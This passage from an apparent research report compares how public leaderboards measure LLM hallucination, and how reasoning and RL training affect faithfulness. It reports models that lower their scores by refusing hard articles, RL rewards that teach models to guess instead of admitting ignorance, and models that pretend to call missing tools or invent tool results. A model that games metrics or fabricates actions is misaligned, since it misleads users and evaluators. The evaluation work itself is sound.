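If $p$ is 1%, a five-sentence summary has an error 4.9% of the time and a fifteen-sentence summary 14.0% of the time. Even with a perfect detector, the model that writes the longer summaries would score nearly three times worse, although its sentences are just as reliable. Real errors tend to cluster in difficult articles, which makes the effect of length smaller than calculated here.

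In the August table, the twenty models with the lowest hallucination rates wrote summaries averaging 75 words, and the twenty with the highest rates averaged 90. If length were the only difference, writing a fifth more would raise the first group's average rate from 1.3% to about 1.5%. The second group's average rate was 18%, so length explains very little of the old ranking as a whole.

Summary length matters more for some pairs of related models. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview wrote 202 words per summary and had a hallucination rate of 16.1%, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote 68 words and had a rate of 3.0%. At Qwen2.5's error rate per word, summaries as long as QwQ's would have a hallucination rate of 8.6%, so length could account for roughly two-fifths of the gap.

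DeepSeek's first R1 made more errors than V3 despite writing shorter summaries (an average of 77 words against 88), so longer output cannot explain the difference. The shorter summaries also count against the idea that R1 elaborated more, and suggest that it replaced material from the article with outside facts. R1-0528 averaged 139 words and still had a much lower error rate than the first R1.

Summary length could have a larger effect on the new articles, because the limit is 20% of the article's length. At 20 words per sentence, a model that used the full limit would write five sentences about a 500-word article and fifteen about a 1,500-word one. The longest articles have about 24,000 words, according to DEV.co, so their summaries could run to 4,800. Vectara found that hallucination rates generally rise with article length. Part of that rise could be due to longer summaries, and part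 to the detector, since detectors make more mistakes on long sources.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite has a hallucination rate of 3.3% and Gemini 3 Pro has one of 13.6%. Gemini 3 Pro's summaries would have to be more than four times as long as Flash-Lite's for length alone to explain that gap. Even a 10% rate would require summaries about three times as long. On the old articles, Grok-4's summaries were only 28% longer than Flash-Lite's, GPT-5's at high effort were 23% longer, and GPT-OSS-120B's were 5% longer. Longer articles may have widened these differences, but probably not enough to make length the main explanation.

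### Refusals and model size

A model can also lower its rate by declining difficult articles. Vectara's repository describes calculating every model's rate from the same 831 documents, which no model had refused, and this would remove the problem. But TechRadar gives GPT-4o's rate as 1.49%, which fits 15 summaries out of about 1,006 but no whole number out of 831 (12 would be 1.44% and 13 would be 1.56%). So Vectara seems to have used all the articles that each model answered, as the launch post describes for the new test.

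A difference in answer rates could explain why two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro have different hallucination rates. The March 2025 version answered 95.1% of the time and had a hallucination rate of 1.1%. The June version answered 99.6% of the time and had a rate of 2.6%. The extra articles that the June version summarized would account for the whole increase if about a third of those summaries were unfaithful, but the table doesn't show whether they were.

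Vectara's launch chart of the top 25 included only models that answered at least 95% of the time, which limits the distortion but doesn't remove it. A model that refused 5% of the articles and hallucinated on 10% of the rest could have had a rate as high as 14.5% if it had answered every article. Refusing is also sometimes correct, since the new prompt includes an instruction to refuse when the text is unreadable.

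Model size is harder to separate from reasoning, because companies usually build their strongest reasoning models on their largest networks. In the May 2026 figures, GPT-5.4 Mini did much better than GPT-5.5, and hallucination rates for Anthropic's three models rose with size, from Haiku to Opus. A large model stores more facts, so it may have more to add to a summary. The old articles did not show this pattern. GPT-5 at high effort beat GPT-5-mini (3.2%) and GPT-5-nano (4.7%) on them, and the smallest models were often the worst. Qwen2.5's rate fell from 25.2% with 0.5 billion parameters to 2.8% with 7 billion, then stayed between 3% and 4.3% in the larger versions. If size does make models add more, it seems to do so only in fairly large models and on harder articles.

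### The claim of a "reasoning tax"

CodingFleet concludes from the new leaderboard that reasoning modes multiply hallucination two or three times "across all model families", and advises readers never to use them for summaries. It supports this with three pairs:

| Treated as the ordinary mode | Treated as the reasoning mode |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4: about 7% | GPT-5, high effort: over 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2: 5.3% | DeepSeek-R1: 11.3% |
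| Grok 3: 5.8% | Grok 4 Fast, reasoning: 20.2% |

Each pair consists of two different models. In the first two pairs, the supposed ordinary mode comes from a later release than the reasoning model, so progress between releases could explain the gap. The figure for GPT-5.4 is also a guess, because CodingFleet's footnote says the leaderboard did not list the base model and gives 8.3% for GPT-5.4 Pro. The Grok pair has the largest gap, but it consists of a full-sized model and the next generation's fast model.

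Some of the smaller differences could come from how the hosting company runs the model. CodingFleet reports 4.1% for Llama 3.3 70B through one hosting service and 4.9% through another, and its figures for DeepSeek-V3.2 range from 5.3% to 6.3%. Hosts may compress a model's parameters or add instructions. Even with 7,731 articles, a gap of less than a point between two models is therefore weak evidence of a difference in how their developers trained them.

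The larger gaps at launch are real differences between products, and they gave anyone choosing a model to summarize long technical documents good reason to test the famous reasoning models before trusting them. They are much weaker evidence about reasoning training, because two of the models with the lowest rates had also been through it. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both have a thinking mode, though Google turns it off by default in Flash-Lite. If reasoning training alone were enough to push a model's rate above 10%, neither should have ranked near the top.

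## Why hallucination leaderboards rank the same models differently

Vectara's leaderboard is the best known of several public hallucination tests, and the others often rank the same models in a different order. On Vectara's old articles, HHEM flagged 14.3% of the summaries by the first DeepSeek-R1 and 1.5% of those by GPT-4o. A public test of confabulation (inventing answers) reverses that order. It gives models recent articles and asks 201 questions that the articles do not answer. The same version of R1 made up answers to 17.3% of the questions, while four versions of GPT-4o made up answers to between 22.3% and 38.1%.

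The results for DeepSeek's spring 2025 updates differ even more between the two tests. R1-0528 and V3-0324 had almost the same hallucination rates on Vectara's old articles, 7.7% and 8.0%. On the confabulation test, R1-0528 invented answers to 12.9% of the questions and V3-0324 to 39.1%.

Both tests could be right about these models, since a model may be prone to adding facts to a summary but not to answering questions that the article leaves open, or the reverse. But two leaderboards can also disagree because one of them measures badly, in which case the disagreement is not evidence about the models.

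### What each test asks and counts

Google's FACTS Grounding covers the widest range of work with documents. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,719 human-written requests about documents averaging 2,500 tokens. The requests include questions, summaries and rewriting, and each prompt includes an instruction to use only the document. The test excludes requests that need creativity, expert knowledge or mathematics. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) combines a second version of this test, which has improved judges, with tests of memory, web search and images.

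FaithJudge, the LLM judge that is given labelled errors in other models' outputs, also has a leaderboard. Tamber and colleagues used the judge to evaluate 511 responses from each model: 222 summaries, 139 answers from retrieved passages and 150 descriptions of businesses from structured data.

Two other tests supply no document. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) consists of factual questions that a model must either answer from memory or decline to answer. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) ask difficult questions and require the model to cite a source for each factual claim.

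| Test | What the model gets | Task | Judge | Unit counted | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara | An article | Summarize it | HHEM | Summary | Left out |
| FaithJudge | An article, passages or business data | Summarize, answer or describe | o3-mini, shown labelled errors | Response | Invalid responses count as hallucinated |
| FACTS Grounding | A document of up to 32,000 tokens | Carry out a request about it | Three LLM judges, improved in the second version | Response | Evasive responses count as inaccurate |
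| Confabulation test | Recent articles | Questions with no answer in the text | People confirmed that the text has no answer | Question | Correct here, but a second set of answerable questions penalizes them |
| HalluHard | Nothing, or web search | Answer over three turns, with citations | GPT-5-mini with web search | Claim (whole response for code) | Add no claims, so have no effect |
| AA-Omniscience | Nothing | Answer factual questions | Artificial Analysis grades each answer | Question | Lower the hallucination rate |

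Hallucination rates can differ greatly depending on whether a leaderboard counts unsupported claims or summaries that contain them. In Zhou and colleagues' study, about 4% of the claims in GPT-5's conversation summaries were unsupported. If errors occurred independently, about 55% of summaries of average length in that study would contain at least one unsupported claim.

Leaderboards also treat refusals differently. A model that refuses to respond on difficult documents can improve its result on Vectara's leaderboard but not on FACTS Grounding, which counts evasive responses as inaccurate.

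Vectara, FaithJudge and FACTS Grounding all measure faithfulness to a source directly. The confabulation test measures one part of it, because an invented answer to a question about an article is an unsupported addition. HalluHard is relevant only when the model can search, because otherwise the model has no source to be faithful to. AA-Omniscience measures factuality and the willingness to abstain.

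Fan and colleagues defend testing models without supplied documents, arguing that tests with a document also measure how well a model follows the instruction to use only that document, so they may not isolate its tendency to hallucinate. They count a statement as a hallucination only if neither the supplied documents nor what the model learned in training supports it. By that definition, R1's correct addition of "cannabis" would not be a hallucination. But people who need a summary of only what the document says depend on the model following that instruction, so their test should measure that too.

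### FaithJudge's ranking beside Vectara's

Tamber and colleagues published FaithJudge's results for 12 models. The table shows six of them, along with their rates on Vectara's old articles. The middle column covers only the 72 summaries of articles from *FaithBench*, which was chosen because detectors disagreed about it.

| Model | FaithJudge, all tasks | FaithJudge, *FaithBench* articles | Vectara, old articles |
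|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (early version) | 7.6% | 25% | 1.1% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.5% | 35% | 0.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 14.9% | 44% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 15.9% | 40% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.1% | 39% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.4% | 44% | 4.0% |

FaithJudge's overall hallucination rates are about 4 to 16 times Vectara's, but the two leaderboards rank the models similarly. Much of the gap in rates comes from harder source documents. Besides the *FaithBench* articles, Tamber and colleagues used sources from *RAGTruth* and dropped any on which none of the original models had hallucinated. FaithJudge's hallucination rate for GPT-4o on *FaithBench* articles, 40%, is also close to the 39% of GPT-4o's summaries in which human annotators had found unwanted hallucinations.

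Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, had the lowest hallucination rate of the 12 models. The reasoning model o3-mini also did better than GPT-4o, with 64 flagged responses against 81, but 12 of GPT-4o's 17 extra errors came from describing businesses. On the other tasks, o3-mini had 46 flagged responses out of 361 and GPT-4o had 51, a difference that could easily be chance. On questions about retrieved passages, o3-mini did slightly worse, with nine errors against seven.

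### Documents, memory and search in FACTS

The FACTS Leaderboard helps separate faithfulness from factuality because Google tested the same 15 models on both. The scores below are percentages of accurate responses. "Parametric" is the closed-book test, and "Search" lets the model use a search tool. The margin of error is about two points for most scores.

| Model | Grounding | Parametric | Search |
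|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 30.6 | 73.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 61.8 | 29.0 | 74.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3 | 16.0 | 67.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.1 | 20.4 | 66.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54.8 | 33.2 | 65.0 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 | 58.6 | 75.3 |
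| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 43.2 | 62.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 51.5 | 64.6 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 43.1 | 15.8 | 67.3 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 | 74.8 |
| o4-mini | 29.3 | 20.5 | 66.2 |

OpenAI's o3 came fourth on Parametric and second to last on Grounding. Gemini 2.5 Flash came second on Grounding, but its Parametric score was a little over half of o3's. Gemini 3 Pro recalled far more facts than Gemini 2.5 Pro but scored five points lower on Grounding. Which model "hallucinates least" could therefore depend on the test.

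Reasoning models are at both ends of the Grounding column. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than the non-reasoning GPT-4.1, while o3 and o4-mini, also OpenAI reasoning models, scored below GPT-4.1 and had the two lowest scores. Whatever made o3 do badly therefore doesn't affect every reasoning model, although a comparison of only o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 would suggest that reasoning training damages faithfulness.

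Google designed the test, and its own models took three of the top four places. FaithJudge gives that result some independent support, because it uses an OpenAI model as its judge and also ranked two Gemini models first and second.

### Questions that an article cannot answer

The confabulation test measures how often a model invents an answer to the 201 unanswerable questions and how often it fails to answer 2,612 other questions whose answers are in the texts. The second rate reveals models that avoid inventing answers by declining everything. The official ranking averages the two rates.

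Four Claude models took the test with thinking on and off:

| Model | Invented answers, thinking off | Invented answers, thinking on | Failed to answer, thinking off | Failed to answer, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.2% | 7.9% | 14.3% | 21.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.4% | 2.5% | 24.2% | 23.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 3.0% | 2.5% | 31.2% | 29.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4.0% | 2.5% | 33.1% | 31.7% |

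Thinking cut Claude 3.7 Sonnet's invented answers by about two-thirds, although some of the gain came from answering less often overall. The other three models already invented so few answers that they improved by only one to six questions. Thinking made no difference to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hallucination rate on Vectara's old articles. It may help a model detect that an answer is missing without making the model less likely to add unsupported claims to a summary.

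OpenAI's reasoning models did much worse than the Claude models. At high effort, o3 invented answers to 24.8% of the questions, o4-mini to 26.7% and o3-mini to 30.7%. At medium effort, o3-mini's rate fell to 27.2%.

The test may favour newer models because it includes only questions to which at least one model invented an answer. All but 17 of the 201 questions date from before February 2025, and models available when they were chosen may have made those errors. This could explain part of R1's advantage over the older versions of GPT-4o. It cannot explain the gap between R1-0528 and V3-0324, because DeepSeek released both after the questions were chosen.

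### Citations that do not support the claim

HalluHard has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Each conversation has three turns, with another language model playing the user and asking the follow-up questions. For every topic except programming, the judge extracts claims from the answers, finds the cited sources and reads them in full, including PDFs. A claim passes if the cited source exists and supports it.

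In one failure, a model correctly cited the paper on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, but wrote that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge", although the paper requires answers that do not change over time. A judge that checked only whether the paper exists would have missed the error.

Without search, Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of 60.0%, and GPT-5.2 with thinking had one of 53.8%. Web search lowered these rates to 30.2% and 38.2%, which also reversed the order of the two models. The results for research questions show what search improved:

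| Model | Wrong or missing source, no search | Wrong or missing source, search | Unsupported content, no search | Unsupported content, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 7.0% | 83.9% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 28.1% | 6.4% | 73.8% | 51.6% |

With search, both models almost always cited a real source, but more than half of GPT-5.2's claims still went beyond what the source supported. This is the HalluHard result closest to faithfulness, but it does not show that GPT-5.2 misreports what it reads. The models could not open PDFs from the links they found, so they may have been describing papers they had seen only in a search result. Fan and colleagues also found that GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often and Claude cited encyclopedias more often, which probably explains much of the difference between them.

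Thinking lowered the hallucination rates of some models on HalluHard. Without search, GPT-5's average rate fell from 71.8% to 64.8% with thinking and GPT-5.2's from 58.8% to 53.8%, but DeepSeek-V3.2's was about the same with thinking off (75.8%) and on (76.8%). On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% without thinking to 28.8% at low effort, rose to 33.5% at medium and fell to 25.7% at high. Models that reasoned more also cited more sources and made more claims. HalluHard doesn't give models a document to summarize, so these results are evidence only about recall and citation.

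### A hallucination rate that leaves out correct answers

AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate is easy to misread, because its denominator leaves out every question that the model answered correctly:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

Suppose a model answers 68.4% of the questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 70%, which means it gave wrong answers to 70% of the remaining 31.6%. It was therefore wrong on 0.70 × 31.6% ≈ 22% of all questions. Reading the 70% as the share of all answers that were wrong would overstate the error rate about threefold.

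Learning more facts can even raise the hallucination rate. If a model gets 50 questions out of 100 right, gets 20 wrong and declines 30, its rate is 20 out of the 50 it didn't get right, or 40%. If it then learns the answers to 25 of the questions it declined, it still gives 20 wrong answers, but its rate rises to 20 out of 25, or 80%.

Artificial Analysis currently lists Claude Fable 5.2, at maximum effort, as the most accurate model, with 79% of questions answered correctly. It also has the highest net score, 67, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It was therefore wrong on about 12% of all questions, or about 57% of those it didn't answer correctly, which is its hallucination rate. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rates, both 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B at 8%. With only 1.7 billion parameters, LFM3-1.7B can't store much factual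 knowledge, so it probably ranks so high because it declines most questions.

The test originally had 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. An LLM agent wrote them from academic and industry sources, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy. This lowered most models' net scores, so scores from before and after the change are not comparable.

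In its November 2025 launch article for AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates. That same month, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a hallucination rate above 10% on the new articles in Vectara's leaderboard. Both results can be true because a model that readily admits it doesn't know an answer can still add things to a summary that aren't in the source.

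### How closely the rankings agree

Rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are. It is 1 when they are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The table gives correlations calculated from the published scores, with low error rates counted as good scores. The label "Vectara" refers to scores on the old articles.

| First ranking | Second ranking | Models | Rank correlation |
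|---|---|---|---|
| FaithJudge | Vectara | 6 | 0.83 |
| FACTS Grounding, second version | Vectara | 6 | 0.77 |
| FACTS Parametric | Vectara | 6 | −0.09 |
| FACTS Grounding, second version | Confabulation test | 9 | 0.46 |
| FACTS Parametric | Confabulation test | 9 | 0.49 |
| FACTS Grounding, second version | FACTS Parametric | 15 | 0.28 |
| FACTS Grounding, second version | FACTS Search | 15 | 0.04 |

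The three tests that measure faithfulness directly rank these models in similar orders, even though they use different documents and judges. Vectara and Google's FACTS share six models here, all of them reasoning models. Vectara's ranking of the six is close to the FACTS ranking for faithfulness and unrelated to the FACTS ranking for memory. So a large part of the disagreement between hallucination leaderboards comes from measuring different things. But six models are weak evidence, because unrelated rankings would reach a correlation of 0.77 about one time in twenty.

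Scores on the confabulation test correlate about as well with memory scores as with grounding scores. Noticing that an answer is missing seems to be a partly separate skill from writing a long response without adding claims the source doesn't contain.

FACTS Grounding's agreement with Vectara's leaderboard may not extend to Vectara's new articles. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 were both in the top four on FACTS Grounding in December 2025, but a month earlier both had hallucination rates above 10% on the new articles. The models' abilities could really differ between the two tasks. Vectara's new set includes technical and legal texts that would need expert knowledge, which Jacovi and colleagues avoided in FACTS Grounding, and its prompt forbids inference. The discrepancy could equally come from the judges used to score the responses.

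### How much the judges contribute

A University of Hong Kong ranking and FACTS Grounding both measure faithfulness, but they order the same models very differently. The Hong Kong ranking scores factual and "faithful" hallucination separately, with higher scores meaning better control. On the faithful score, o3 got 100 and o4-mini 96, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 84 and GPT-4.1 at 80. FACTS Grounding has o3 and o4-mini at the bottom and Gemini 2.5 Pro at the top. For the six models on both lists, the rank correlation is about −0.15.

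Both organizations set out to measure faithfulness, so the difference between faithfulness and factuality cannot explain this conflict. HKU's test may be too small or too easy to separate the models. Its leading models' faithfulness scores are all multiples of four, as they would be if the test had 25 equally weighted items. If it does, Claude Opus 4's drop from 96 to 92 with thinking on amounts to one item.

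FACTS had its own problems with judges. Jacovi and colleagues compared the original three with human labels on about 400 responses, 13% of which were inaccurate. These are the error rates with the best prompt for each judge:

| Judge | Inaccurate responses accepted | Accurate responses rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 11% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 17% |

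On average, the judges accepted 45% of the inaccurate responses and rejected 11% of the accurate ones. At those rates, a true gap of 15 points between two models would shrink to about seven. The set contained only a few dozen inaccurate responses, so the acceptance rates for them are imprecise.

The second version's new judges seem to be stricter. When Google DeepMind (2024) launched the original test, an experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash led with 83.6%. A year later, no model reached 75% on the second version, and Google's models are unlikely to have become less faithful in that time. Scores from the two versions should therefore not be compared.

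Tamber and colleagues tested the effect of the judge directly by having three models judge the same responses, including ones they had written. The table shows how many of 511 responses each judge flagged.

| Model that wrote the responses | Judged by o3-mini | Judged by Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judged by Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52 | 31 | 71 |
| o3-mini | 64 | 29 | 94 |
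| Llama 4 Maverick | 105 | 72 | 110 |

Depending on the judge, the number of o3-mini responses flagged ranges from 29 to 94, a hallucination rate of 6% to 18%, but the order of the models hardly changes. All three judges ranked Llama 4 Maverick last, including Llama itself, and none ranked its own responses first. Gemini put o3-mini ahead of itself by two responses, and o3-mini put Gemini ahead. A model's position relative to others on the same leaderboard is therefore more trustworthy than its hallucination rate.

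Rankings can still be wrong. Tamber and colleagues compared FaithJudge's and Vectara's rankings of ten models with one based on human labels, counting every kind of hallucination. Of the 45 possible pairs of models, FaithJudge ordered six differently from the human annotators, and Vectara's leaderboard ordered 16 differently. A random ranking would differ on about 22. Some of Vectara's 16 may not be HHEM's mistakes, because Vectara ranked the models on its whole set of articles, while the annotators and FaithJudge used only the difficult ones in *FaithBench*.

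HalluHard's judge has a smaller but similar weakness. On about 120 claims from research answers, it agreed with two human annotators 97.0% of the time on whether the source was right, but only 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on the second question. A gap of a few points between two models on HalluHard could therefore come from the judge, but Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate halves with web search, a drop too large for the judge to explain.

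## Models trained on mathematics and code, tested before and after

Several research groups have compared the same model before and after training on mathematics or code, or nearly so. Most measured something other than faithfulness, such as recall of facts or willingness to say "I don't know", so their results are relevant here only if the same changes would affect how models use documents.

### Answering from memory

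Yao and colleagues tested twelve reasoning models, and a non-reasoning relative of each, on questions from two closed-book tests, SimpleQA and TriviaQA. They did not train any of the models themselves. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each pair, with the non-reasoning model first.

| Reasoning training | Non-reasoning model | Reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
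| SFT, then RL | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| SFT, then RL | Qwen3-32B, thinking off | Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| SFT, then RL | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| SFT, then RL | GLM-4-32B-Base | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| RL only | MiMo-7B-Base | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| RL only | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
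| RL only | Qwen2.5-32B | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Distillation | Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| Distillation | Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| Distillation | Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| Distillation | Llama-3.3-70B | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| Distillation | Qwen3-14B-Base | Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

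All four models that went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then reinforcement learning improved on both tests. Reinforcement learning alone mostly lowered accuracy, and MiMo-7B lost two-thirds of its TriviaQA score. The distilled models' average score across the two tests fell by 0.4 to 9.6 points. Yao and colleagues conclude that SFT followed by reinforcement learning makes hallucination less likely, but that either stage alone makes it more likely.

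In the comparisons behind that conclusion, the three rows for RL-only models are real before-and-after tests, because they compare each model with the base model it started from. Of the first four rows, only the comparison of GLM-4-32B-Base with GLM-4-Z1-32B comes close to that. DeepSeek did not train R1 from V3, and the Qwen3-32B row shows the effect of switching thinking on. Researchers also disagree about the full sequence of SFT followed by reinforcement learning. A 2025 paper by Li and Ng, cited by Hu and colleagues, found that reinforcement learning often increases hallucination even after SFT.

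Some of the lost accuracy comes from models that never finish answering. In what Yao and colleagues call "flaw repetition", the model repeats the same faulty idea in slightly different words until it runs out of space. Asked what a character in *House of the Dragon* said about fear, DeepMath-Zero kept repeating one invented line and gave no answer. In another failure, "think-answer mismatch", the final answer differs from the one the chain of thought reached. Asked who founded a jazz group, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B settled on Freddie Keppard, the dataset's answer, in its chain of thought but gave Fred Hager as its final answer.

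On TriviaQA, 14.7% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers showed flaw repetition and 4.3% showed a mismatch, compared with 5.8% and 1.0% for GLM-4-Z1-32B. DeepMath-Zero got 65.6% of the questions wrong, so the two faults affected at most 12.5% of all questions. Even if DeepMath-Zero would have answered all of those correctly without these faults, about 8 points of its 20-point drop would remain unexplained.

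Yao and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They asked each question ten times and measured confidence as the share of responses that gave the most common answer. If answers with 90% agreement are right only 70% of the time, the error for that group is 0.2, and the average over all groups is the expected calibration error. This error rose from 0.114 to 0.156 for DeepMath-Zero and from 0.110 to 0.183 for Qwen3-14B, but fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B. The first two models had become more consistent than their accuracy justified.

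Yao and colleagues' further finding that RL-only and distilled models lose the internal signal of their own uncertainty is doubtful. They trained a classifier to predict from a model's internal state whether its answer would be right. Nearly all the classifier's reported accuracies are identical to the models' TriviaQA scores, including 15.5% for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero. Reversing the predictions of a yes/no classifier with 15.5% accuracy would give 84.5% accuracy, so the table probably contains the wrong numbers.

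Yao and colleagues removed the Wikipedia excerpts from TriviaQA, so MiMo-7B-RL-Zero's low score shows only that the model had trouble recalling facts or completing an answer. Asking the same models the same questions with the excerpts attached would test whether they can still use a source.

### OpenAI's questions about people

The best-known closed-book figures come from OpenAI, whose system card for o3 and o4-mini includes results on PersonQA, an internal set of questions about people. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced the table on his blog:

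| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

OpenAI says only that the second figure measures how often the model hallucinated. If it is the share of all questions that the model answered wrongly, o1 left 37% of the questions unanswered, o4-mini 16% and o3 only 8%. o3 got more questions right than o1, but on this reading a larger share of its answers were also wrong (36% against 25%). In a passage that Willison quotes, OpenAI says it expected o4-mini to do badly because smaller models have less knowledge of the world.

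These figures are weak evidence on whether reasoning training causes hallucination, because all three models had been through it. A news article, *OpenAIs o3 and o4-mini hallucinate way higher than previous models* (2025), gives PersonQA rates for two non-reasoning models, 30% for GPT-4o and 19% for GPT-4.5. The first reasoning model, o1, did better than both, and o3 did about as badly as GPT-4o. The ranking also changes when the models are given a document. On Vectara's old articles, o4-mini had a lower hallucination rate than o3.

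### Problems with missing information

A mathematics problem is itself a short source text, and a model can add information that it doesn't contain. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested whether training on solvable problems makes models invent the information missing from unsolvable ones. They trained three Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 40,000 competition problems using PPO, the algorithm from which GRPO derives. In every prompt, they instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer.

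OpenAI's o3-mini made problems unsolvable by deleting a key fact, making a condition vague or introducing a contradiction. In one original problem, a number is erased from a list of consecutive whole numbers starting at 1. The problem gives the average of the remaining numbers and asks which number was erased. The answer is 7. The altered version omits the starting number, so many answers are possible, but a model trained in the standard way assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37. The problem doesn't support that assumption, so this test is closer to measuring faithfulness than a quiz about people is.

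Training reduced refusals in all four models. On unanswerable word problems written by people, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. All four models rarely refused even before training, so most of their tendency to answer was already there.

The reward explains the direction of the change. A wrong answer and a refusal both receive 0, while a guess with a 5% chance of being right has an average reward of 0.05. Training therefore favours guessing over refusing, however unlikely the guess is to be right.

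Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded models for answering "I don't know" to them. The table compares models trained this way with models given standard training.

| Model | Refused word problems, standard | Refused word problems, mixed | Refused factual questions, standard | Refused factual questions, mixed | MATH-500 accuracy, standard | MATH-500 accuracy, mixed |
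|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% | 70% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% | 72% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% | 70% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% | 43% | 40% |

Three of the four models learned to refuse most unanswerable problems and lost little or no accuracy on MATH-500, a set of solvable problems. The smallest model needed a training mix with 30% unanswerable problems. The models had to learn which problems lacked information, since refusing at random cannot explain the improvement. With 10% unanswerable problems, a model that always refuses gets an average reward of 0.10, while one that always answers and gets half the solvable problems right averages 0.45.

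The results for factual questions are less convincing. Shi and colleagues used factual questions that have no answer, such as where all aliens are located, and did not include answerable ones for comparison. A model that refuses 99% of the unanswerable questions might refuse many ordinary ones too. A response also counts as a refusal only if the answer box contains the exact words "I don't know", so a model that wrote "cannot be determined" would count as having invented an answer.

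Even so, this is good evidence that an outcome-only reward on solvable problems can teach a model to fill in missing information. It also suggests that the cause is the choice of problems and rewards, which a developer can easily change.

### Tools that do not exist

*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect on requests that a model cannot carry out. The test has 296 requests for each of two situations. In one, the user asks for a tool, such as a restaurant address finder, but the prompt provides no tools. In the other, the prompt provides only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The model should say that it lacks the tool. An LLM judge, DeepSeek-R1, counts a hallucination if the model pretends to use a missing tool, uses the irrelevant one or makes up a result.

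The experiment closest to this report's question used GRPO to train a model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that involve no tools. The hallucination rate rose in both situations as accuracy on the mathematics improved. Yin and colleagues also compared the model's internal activity before and after training. On mathematics problems it stayed very similar, scoring above 0.9 on a scale where 1 means identical. On requests for tools, similarity fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers. The training evidently changed how the model processed requests that were absent from the training data, but this change doesn't show what caused the hallucinations.

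A second experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on tasks that do require tools, with and without a chain of thought before each call.

| Model | Hallucinated, no tool | Hallucinated, irrelevant tool | Score on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without thinking | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with thinking | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

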